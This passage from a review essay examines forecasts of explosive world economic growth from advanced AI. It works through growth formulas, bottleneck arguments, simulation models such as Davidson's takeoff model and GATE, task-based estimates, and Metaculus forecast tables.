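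Anton Korinek, an economist who reviewed drafts of the report, suggested that a "virtual" economy of AI systems might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it traded with grew more slowly. Davidson finds the idea intriguing and lists it among the reasons very fast growth might be possible. But it would complicate a forecast about GWP, because the result would depend on how much of the virtual economy's output statisticians counted.

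The most serious objection is that something other than labour could hold growth back. Ben Jones and Chad Jones, who both commented on Davidson's report, described a version of this objection in a 2017 paper with Philippe Aghion. In their model, a single essential task that nobody can automate eventually limits the whole economy, however well machines do everything else. Davidson replies that people may automate every task or reorganise work to avoid the ones they can't. Even if they don't, he thinks growth could be explosive for a while. For example, if care work were the only work that couldn't be automated, it would at first account for a small share of spending, and the rest of the economy could boom until care accounted for most spending. This reply is stronger for a forecasting question that requires one year of 30% growth than for one that requires growth to last.

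Other possible bottlenecks include regulation, the supply of raw materials and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. Davidson replies that people would have enormous incentives to remove these bottlenecks, and that it would be enough for a single country to do so. But if that country started with 5% of world output and grew at 35% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, world growth would take about 17 years to reach 30%.

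Davidson puts the probability that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, and says he has spent very little time on the question. The headline figure is sensitive to this judgement. Someone who thought a bottleneck was 80% likely could give explosive growth at most a 20% chance of following advanced AI. Multiplying that by Davidson's 30% probability for advanced AI gives at most 6%.

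## What must hold for automation to raise growth tenfold?

Davidson estimated at least a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow advanced AI, but he had spent little time on what might prevent it. A few simple formulas show that the chance depends on how much machines cost, how quickly they take over people's work, and how much of that work they can't do.

### Growth when machines do all the work

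Today, an economy can't grow for long just by adding machines. A second lorry is little use to a firm with one driver, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines can also drive, repair and manage, this limit disappears. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and output is proportional to capital, the total stock of machines, buildings and other equipment. The growth rate is:

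growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Suppose that each year a fully automated economy produces output equal to one third of its capital, saves 25% of that output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear (depreciation). It would then grow 3.3% a year. Full automation could therefore leave growth about where it is now, although growth would no longer require more workers or better technology.

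Higher saving alone can't raise growth to 30%, because growth would be only 28% even if people reinvested all output. At a 25% saving rate, 30% growth requires annual output per unit of capital to rise to 1.4, so machines must produce their own value in about nine months instead of three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate whether AI could do this from the cost of an artificial worker. If the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, hardware to match it costs about $15,000 at the prices they use. They assume this hardware, with suitable software, does as much as an average American worker, who produces over $100,000 a year. When the other equipment workers need is included, their figures imply output of about 1.5 per unit of capital, slightly more than necessary. They conclude that saving 20% of output would be enough for explosive growth if depreciation is negligible.

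This result is sensitive to its inputs. If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, a high estimate that the paper also considers, an artificial worker costs $150,000. Output per unit of capital is then 0.30, and an economy that saves 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to depreciation grows by 2.6% a year instead of 33%. Faster depreciation also lowers growth. The paper's price calculation assumes that chips last three years, and if a third of the AI hardware wears out each year, growth with the cheaper workers falls from 33% to 13%.

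Hardware also gets cheaper. At the rate they cite, the same as Cotra's, its price would fall tenfold in about eight years, which would cancel out the higher estimate for the brain. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the higher chip prices that a rush to build artificial workers might cause. It makes explosive growth plausible without any new technology, but not the default outcome.

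If the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much each, which may be harder without new products. Human population growth avoids this problem because it adds consumers as well as workers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over and needs no new inventions.

### When machines also do research

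Suppose that all work is automated. Output per unit of capital starts at one third, and technical progress raises it by 2% a year. Faster production pays for more machines, so growth rises every year and reaches 30% after about seventy years. If progress is 10% a year, growth reaches 30% after about eleven years. In today's economy, steady technical progress produces steady growth instead.

Machines could also speed up the progress itself, although ideas tend to get harder to find. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the outcome depends on two numbers. β measures how much output rises when capital does, and equals 1 if doubling the machines doubles output. r does the same for research. They use an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy, which means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25%. Growth accelerates if:

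β + r > 1

Doubling both the machines and the research effort multiplies output by 2^(β + r). If β + r is above 1, output more than doubles, and the economy can complete the next doubling sooner. With full automation and β equal to 1, output rises by a factor of 2.5. In today's economy, β for machines alone is about 0.3, because people do the rest of the work. The sum is then 0.62, well below 1, so in the model, investment and research haven't already set off an acceleration.

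The condition still holds if β is as low as 0.69, so shortages of things that machines can't make, such as land, don't necessarily prevent acceleration. But Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration might be short and end before growth reaches 30%.

### When some work stays human

Now suppose that machines take over tasks worth 90% of output, and only people can do the remaining 10%. How much this limits the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, output compared with today is:

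output = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

M and H are the amounts of machine and human work on these tasks, relative to today. If H stays at 1, ten times as much machine work multiplies output by 5.3, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 9.2. However large M gets, output can't rise more than tenfold.

The tenfold limit assumes that people who lose their jobs to machines don't move into the remaining human work. If they all moved and were equally good at it, H would also rise tenfold and the limit would be a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu use the higher figure. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes no such move in similar examples. The true limit is probably in between, because displaced workers can change occupations, but retraining an accountant as a nurse, for example, takes more than a year.

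| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers move? | Largest rise in output | Average growth if it takes 10 years | Average growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 100 times | 58% | 17% |
| 0.3 | No | 2.7 times | 10% | 3% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27 times | 39% | 12% |

A tenfold rise in output would be an economic revolution if it happened within a decade, but very good growth if it took three. Whether a question about 30% growth resolves yes therefore depends largely on how fast automation happens.

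Growth in the best single year, however, can be well above the average. In the first row, if machines take over 9% of the original tasks each year for ten years, with unlimited output on each, output grows by 10% in the first year and by 90% in the tenth. Growth speeds up because each remaining human task limits total output more as fewer are left. It passes 30% in each of the last three years. If machines take over 3% of tasks each year for thirty years instead, growth peaks at exactly 30% in the final year, which falls short because the Manifold question requires more than 30%. If the displaced workers do move, growth passes that threshold in each of the last four years.

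The assumption of unlimited machine work is itself generous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million artificial workers. That would be a small addition to a workforce of billions, so output could not jump until new chips were built.

The elasticity is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for how easily one task replaces another. A firm can replace workers with machines by automating one more task, even if no task can replace any other, so estimates for capital and labour are probably too high for this calculation, which makes the lower rows of the table more plausible.

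### Weak links in the past and future

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest of the economy weak links. In their examples, these tasks keep the gains from automating other work small. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. In their figures, all work that someone could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of GDP. Automating it with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 20% at 0.3. Even the 50% gain, spread over ten years, would add only about 4% a year.

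Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. They find that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines had kept improving, at least 87% of the later productivity growth would not have happened. These estimates suggest that better machines do little for growth unless firms also automate more tasks.

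The weakest part of the estimate is the record of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got this record by asking ChatGPT, and call it a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Their results don't rule out explosive growth. If people must always do 5% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume to be 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In between, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The outcome then depends on a number Φ, roughly:

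Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and the 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In private business, x has been about 1.7%, which puts Φ almost exactly at 1. In the computer industry, x has been about 4%, and Φ is about 2. So a modest speed-up in automation could push the economy's Φ above 1, although in the simulations the explosion still takes decades. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

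Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. For example, computers can already invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

### The odds in Epoch AI's review

Erdil and Besiroglu's review for the research institute Epoch AI covers three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. The three in favour are the routes described above: accelerating growth from machine research, a fast-growing stock of artificial workers, and a jump in output from rapid automation. They consider the last the least robust. They don't put a probability on any of the three, but they rate how likely each objection is to prevent explosive growth, using words that stand for ranges of probability.

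| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains give governments strong reasons to relax the rules | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Land and energy use could each grow roughly a hundredfold or more | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Supervision would have to keep about a quarter of tasks human | 10–33% |
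| Statistics miss the growth | GDP estimates in rich countries have had no consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | More artificial workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | This probably applies to only 5–10% of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace workers in general | 1–10% |
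| Physical laws limit output | The economy is still very far from these limits | 1–10% |

Each of the nine objections looks weak on its own, but if they were independent, the chance that none prevents explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth "about as likely as not", which means 33–66% on their scale.

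The difference comes from their view that the objections are either all right or all wrong. If AI is extremely good at solving problems, it will help people get around both shortages and research difficulties, and several of the objections depend on the same low elasticity of substitution. This is sensible, but it makes the headline odds depend on how closely the objections are linked, which nobody has measured.

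The review also gives these odds for two different claims. Its introduction gives "about even" odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by the end of this century, which already allows for the chance that the automation never comes. Its discussion gives about the same odds of explosive growth if AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century, and describes anything below 20% as unreasonably low. The review's arguments support only the second, conditional claim. In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu say that they find the unconditional claim plausible too but don't argue for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the even odds without the condition, so a reader could easily take them for a forecast that already allows for AI arriving late or never.

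Both versions can be true because "about even" covers a wide range. In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at about 80% and the chance of explosive growth if it arrives at 65%. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 52%. If the conditional chance were 50%, the overall chance would be 40%.

### Regulation, physical limits and slow adoption

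Matt Clancy, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, saw only a 10–20% chance that explosive growth would follow such AI. The debate defined explosive growth differently, as at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least ten years. Clancy took this to mean 20% a year and put most of his probability near that minimum. The 30% threshold is harder to reach, but a forecasting question usually requires only one year of such growth, so his estimate doesn't translate directly into odds for the Manifold question.

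The AI's abilities are also slightly unclear. The debate concerns AI that can do most or all tasks people now do, but Clancy's own summary of it, *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, describes AI that can do any *mental* work. If people still do the physical work, Jones and Tonetti's examples suggest a fairly small effect.

Besiroglu argues that governments will struggle to restrict AI because the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. A training run that costs $100 million would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and stopping everyone who could afford that would require enormous surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu add that from the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology at home, but smugglers got both out anyway.

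These arguments are strongest against limits on training AI or spreading it abroad. Clancy is mainly concerned with ordinary rules on using AI, such as professional licences, planning permission and drug trials. A government can enforce those without watching every computer, because hospitals and building sites are hard to hide. Clancy expects governments to update the rules eventually, but slowly. Besiroglu replies, as Davidson does, that the potential gains give people strong reasons to remove such obstacles. Rules that slow automation could be enough to change the answer to a question about 30% growth.

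Physical limits on total output matter less. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, output could grow at 30% a year for 16 years before the habitable land ran out.

How fast people and machines can build is a more serious constraint. China grew only about 15% a year even at its best, and 30% growth would require the whole world to grow twice that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu don't think this is far-fetched if AI helps with the building. They also make a rough estimate from history. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way, which suggests a 40% chance of another before growth rises tenfold again. They settle on a substantially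 lower figure, which is reasonable because a single past bottleneck is very little evidence either way.

Some processes take time no matter how many machines are available. Clancy mentions growing crops, waiting for diseases to progress in medical trials, and building rockets to test them. Besiroglu suggests replacing some tests with simulations and running many experiments at once, such as launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy considers these ideas speculative. They would help research more than production, since planting more fields doesn't make crops grow faster.

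Slow adoption is the strongest of the three objections. Clancy uses a simplified version of the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones to explain why a century of automation hasn't accelerated growth. In the model, inventing new technology requires completing many tasks, all of them essential. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people they replace help with the rest. But each task also needs 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to accelerate, automation has to become much faster or reach every task.

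Earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them. Besiroglu argues that AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many jobs at once with fewer changes. He thinks there will be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of there being enough for the first 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible transition.

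Within that range, a question about 30% growth could resolve either way. As the table of growth rates shows, a tenfold rise over thirty years averages only 8% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu can reply that much of the growth would come at the end, when machines take over the last tasks. But machines would have to reach those tasks first, and Clancy doubts they will. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down in different industries, and thinks that where AI succeeds completely, an industry's output may become so cheap that it makes up very little of GDP.

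The disagreement has changed little since. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of it to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth*, also emphasizes timing. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

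## What growth do simulated economies with AI produce?

The formulas for automation show what a tenfold rise in growth would require, but not when it would happen. To estimate a date, researchers simulate economies. They make assumptions about how AI improves, calculate how much work it takes over each year, and add up the resulting output. Growth in these simulations ranges from barely above normal to well over 100% a year. Most of that variation comes from how much of people's work the modellers let AI take over, and how quickly.

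### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) extended Cotra's calculation into a model of the whole economy. In the model, weaker AI does some of the work, including research on chips and algorithms, so progress speeds up before the final system exists.

The model repeats four steps. It first calculates the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

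effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means how efficiently the algorithms use computation, so doubling it counts the same as doubling the hardware.

Effective compute then determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks are all the parts of people's jobs that they could do remotely or that happen in the brain. Davidson's best guess is that a training run of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can perform 20% of these tasks, and that 10^36 FLOP is enough for 100%. He is very uncertain about this ten-thousandfold gap and thinks anything from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million is plausible.

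The third step is output. If AI takes over a share x of all tasks and people move to the remaining ones, a simplified version of the model multiplies output by something between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

When half of all tasks are automated, twice as many people work on each remaining task. Output doubles if AI just keeps pace on its own tasks, and rises eightfold if AI workers are unlimited. The eightfold rise is two cubed, and the exponent of 3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. The full model also includes machines and buildings that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold if capital stayed the same.

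Finally, the economy spends some of its output on chips and research, and the cycle starts again. Davidson sets this spending by rules of thumb. Investment follows existing trends until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, the world "wakes up", spending on hardware research grows by about 17% a year, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

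Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from his ranges. The median date at which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. AI could do so before 2030 in a tenth of the runs, and still couldn't by 2100 in at least another tenth. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them, and that there are enough chips to run the AI workers.

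The median doubling times of GWP before that date can be converted into growth rates:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of GWP | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth is therefore close to normal ten years before full automation becomes possible, and it passes 30% about two years before. Given the median date for full automation becoming possible, explosive growth would start around 2041.

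Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high, because the model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is ready. If every firm took three years to adopt it, the boom would mostly start later. But if some firms took one year and others fifteen, the same gains would be spread over a longer period, and growth in the fastest year could be far lower. The model also leaves out AI's effect on research in fields other than chips and AI software, such as medicine or materials, which would raise growth.

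He considered defining takeoff as the time it takes annual GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30%. He instead used the share of cognitive tasks AI can automate, because bottlenecks could keep GDP growth low even while AI's abilities grew very quickly. In the median run, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of these tasks to 100%. His own median is also three years, but after allowing for delays the model ignores, he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years. He calls these probabilities "massively in flux". The model forecasts what AI could do, and its growth figures assume that people use those abilities immediately.

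The dates depend heavily on how much computation full automation needs. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033. The time between automating 20% and 100% of tasks also fell, from 2.9 years to 1.7, partly because a smaller training run uses only a small part of the world's chips and so leaves developers room to scale up very quickly.

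A higher compute requirement delays Davidson's date less than Cotra's. With Davidson's best guesses for the other inputs, raising the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP moves his date from 2044 to 2050, while the same change delays Cotra's by 12 years. In that comparison, Davidson also widens the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, which gives partly capable AI more time to speed up research and raise output before AI can do every task.

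### GATE and its optimising planner

Davidson calls his investment rules "hacky". Epoch AI's model in *GATE* (2025) instead uses a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the world economy. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to maximize people's satisfaction from consumption over time, giving less weight to the future than to the present. By default, the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will proceed.

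Output in GATE is:

Y = T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is GWP, K is ordinary capital, and F is inputs in fixed supply, such as land. The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. T is "effective labour", which combines people and AI workers across all tasks. AI workers can do the automated tasks, but only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default, a little lower than Davidson's.

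The share of automated tasks again depends on effective compute. It is zero until compute reaches a threshold, by default around 10^30.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase beyond that automates the same additional share, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 FLOP, a default that Epoch AI takes from Cotra's anchors. Letting a trained model compute for longer on each problem can count as up to 300 times more training compute, which makes automation begin much sooner.

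In its launch announcement for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported simulated growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during the period of automation, or about 6% to 60% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world output grows by 23% in 2027 under GATE's default settings. Simulated growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%.

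These results differ greatly from Jones and Tonetti's examples, in which automating a third of the economy raises GDP by half at most. The main reasons are that displaced workers in GATE move to other tasks and that automation happens very fast. With the default elasticity and unlimited AI workers, automating 30% of tasks could raise effective labour at most about 2.5-fold. This limit would rise by 44% in one year if the automated share went from 25% to 35% in that time, but by less than 4% a year if the same change took a decade.

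Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure "extremely unlikely" to be right, and it astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE.

Growth is high because the planner invests an enormous amount. Under the default settings, the planner should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The model's estimate of actual spending on compute at the start of that year is about $200 billion. Potlogea and Ho treat the difference partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they accept that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even if they are right about underinvestment, the growth figure depends on the world actually spending what the planner should, and the plan doesn't forecast that it will.

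To make the results more realistic, Epoch AI added three optional settings that slow growth. One makes AI research less rewarding to the planner, as it would be to a company whose competitors copy its ideas. Another makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The last stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on, and the planner giving a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

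The brakes reduce investment surprisingly little. The first two together lower initial spending on AI from 24% of world output to around 15%. Potlogea and Ho argue that adding more and more bottlenecks risks tuning the model to produce a result somebody wanted. That worry is reasonable, but the remaining gap between simulated and actual investment suggests that the model still lacks at least one important brake.

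GATE leaves out some things that would slow growth and others that would speed it up. The model has no delays in adopting AI and no competition between companies. It doesn't treat physical work separately, so software alone can replace a bricklayer. It also has no technical progress outside AI. According to *GATE*, including such progress could make growth accelerate without limit, and a planner can't sensibly choose between paths that all lead to infinite consumption.

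Changing the computation needed for full automation shows how uncertain the timing is. Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. Applying the documentation's formula, with the other settings left alone, gives the compute at which AI can do 30% of tasks:

| Needed to automate all tasks | Needed to automate 30% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 10^30.2 FLOP |
| 10^36.5 FLOP (default) | 10^32.3 FLOP |
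| 10^41 FLOP | 10^35.1 FLOP |

The highest value in the right-hand column is about 80,000 times the lowest. In Davidson's simple calculation, where people invest more but AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years. At that pace, an 80,000-fold increase would take about ten years. It would take less time in GATE, because the planner invests far more.

Epoch AI says that GATE's predictions "are not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts" and that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns. GATE is best read as a demonstration that a fairly standard economic model can produce explosive growth before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho think the model is evidence against putting the chance of growth above 30% this century at either less than 1% or more than 99%.

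### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, compare this case with one in which some tasks always remain beyond AI. They divide work into very small tasks of different complexity, and machines take over more complex ones as technology improves. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

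Wages can also fall before that if machines take over many tasks at once, because the economy may not have enough capital to employ everyone on the remaining tasks. If capital builds up fast enough, wages can keep rising as automation continues. The same path of AI progress can therefore produce fast output growth with either rising or falling wages.

Once machines can do everything, output can grow as fast as people add capital. Later work cites growth of more than 18% a year from these scenarios. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, 18% growth requires annual output equal to 92% of the value of all capital. The 18% figure depends on assuming full automation and is not evidence of how likely full automation is.

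### Why some estimates are so low

At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add roughly 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years. Potlogea and Ho summarise his view as a rise in American GDP of less than 2% over a decade. The OECD's economists estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 4% to 14% over ten years.

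Estimates of this kind come from task-based accounting, which needs only a few multiplications. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a model of the American economy, using both low and high assumptions so readers can see what drives the result. The paper was published through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. It describes three scenarios for 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

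Their results for productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, closely follow this rule:

rise in productivity ≈ share of tasks done with AI × gain per task × labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is 60%. The gain is a logarithm, so a gain of 0.30 makes a task done with AI about 35% more productive, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles its productivity.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
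|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with or take over | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Rise in productivity, by the rule | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Rise in productivity, in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
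| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario's productivity gain equals Acemoglu's ten-year figure but comes sooner. Raising only the share of tasks done with AI from 4% to 30% would increase the productivity gain from 0.7% to 5.4%. Raising only the gain per task to its extreme value would increase the productivity gain to 1.9%. Most of the difference between the scenarios therefore comes from the share of tasks done with AI rather than the gain per task.

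GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes investment more profitable, so the economy adds capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32% higher than it would without AI. The gain falls to 21% if capital is hard to add and rises to 43% if investors supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return.

The gap between low and high forecasts depends most on whether forecasters assume that AI's share of the work stays small or keeps growing. In low estimates, AI helps with a limited set of tasks, and the gain is a one-off improvement spread over several years. In GATE and Davidson's model, the set of tasks grows with compute until it includes all the work each model covers, and the extra output pays for more compute. The elasticity of substitution explains much less of the gap. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in GATE or Davidson's model,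 yet growth still reaches 15%.

This also means a low estimate for the next decade can be compatible with explosive growth later. In Davidson's median results, growth is only 3.3% ten years before AI could do all cognitive work. Somebody who expected AI to reach that point in 2045 could agree with Acemoglu about the years up to 2035. But Acemoglu's estimate conflicts with GATE's default path, in which growth accelerates almost immediately.

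Growth in the extreme scenario reaches only about half the 30% threshold, and the scenario covers only the United States. If the rest of the world, which produces three quarters of output, grew by 3%, world output would grow by about 6%. A question about explosive growth would therefore clearly resolve "no", even though the scenario would be a dramatic change for Americans, with almost 18% of cognitive workers unemployed.

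Better robots and a larger effect of AI on research could both raise growth further. The model applies AI only to cognitive work and leaves out improvements in robots, which is the main reason the simulation stops at 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because physical tasks hold the research back. Korinek and colleagues note that their model can't produce the research-driven explosion that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled in 2026, and that their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably too low.

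They also used the model to turn ordinary people's expectations into growth rates. In August 2026, they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Among the 3,259 who answered all the necessary questions, the median set of answers implied GDP growth of 5.3% in the year to January 2030. A quarter gave answers that implied growth of 10% or more, which no rich country has sustained for long, though few of them probably think of themselves as predicting such a rate. The median respondent expected AI to be able to match a professional on six of the survey's eight tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do.

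The table below lists the highest growth reported for each model, or the extra growth from AI where the estimate takes that form.

| Model | Assumption about AI | Region | Highest growth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Helps with a small, limited set of tasks | United States | 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year | Average over ten years |
| OECD | Helps with a larger but still limited set of tasks | Advanced economies | 0.4–1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth a year | Average over ten years |
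| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Used for 4% of tasks | United States | 2.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Used for 12% of tasks | United States | 5.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Used for 30% of tasks | United States | 15.4% | Year to January 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | Takes over ever more complex tasks, possibly all of them | A simplified economy | Above 18%, as later work cites it | Depends on the scenario |
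| *GATE*, default settings | Can eventually do every task, and the planner knows it | World | 23% in 2027, then above 30% | Once AI can do 50–70% of tasks |
| *GATE*, all three brakes on | Can eventually do every task, but the planner is unsure | World | Above 30% | Near full automation |
| Davidson | Can do all cognitive tasks by 2043 (median) and is used immediately | World | 169%, a year before that point | About 2042 |

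## What do forecasting platforms ask about world growth, and what do they answer?

The simulations show what growth would follow from given assumptions about AI, but most don't estimate how likely those assumptions are. Users of forecasting websites do give probabilities, though not necessarily based on a model. Metaculus and Manifold together have more than a dozen questions about world growth, and in 2025 their users put the chance of explosive growth before 2043 at anywhere from 15% to 45%.

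### What Metaculus users forecast

Three Metaculus questions have come up already: the first year in which world GDP exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year, the chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI, and the outcome of Caplan's bet with Barnett.

Other questions set a lower growth threshold but a longer interval. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) requires a decade of growth at about twice the usual rate. WilliamKiely (2020) asks in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles...* whether world output will double in four years before 2050, which would take growth of 18.9% a year. Two more questions are about the order of doublings. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output...* (2018) requires a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, and Metaculus'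 *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling...* (2022) requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Some questions tie growth to AGI. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world...* (2021), forecasters estimate the gap between AGI and the first year in which GDP is 25% above its earlier peak. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual...* (2024) is about the growth rate. Most of the others are about simple quantities, such as the century's highest growth rate in Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be...* and output in Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047, in trillions of...* (2020).

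| Metaculus question | Combined forecast | 25th to 75th percentile | Forecasters | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year with world GDP above 130% of every earlier year | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 | Autumn 2025 |
| World GDP doesn't pass 130% of its earlier peak by January 2043 (Caplan wins) | 85% | – | 43 | November 2025 |
| Growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI | 58% | – | 174 | October 2025 |
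| World output doubles in some four-year period before 2050 | 43% | – | 92 | October 2025 |
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | – | 222 | October 2025 |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 61% | – | 45 | October 2025 |
| First ten-year period with average growth above 6% | December 2052 | December 2037 to 2123 | 36 | June 2025 |
| Years from AGI to the first year with GDP 25% above every earlier year | 3.4 | −1.6 to 13.7 | 65 | November 2025 |
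| Average growth five years after AGI | 9.4% | 3.9% to 23.3% | 32 | June 2025 |
| Highest growth in any year this century | 11.3% | 7.2% to 28.9% | 52 | August 2026 |
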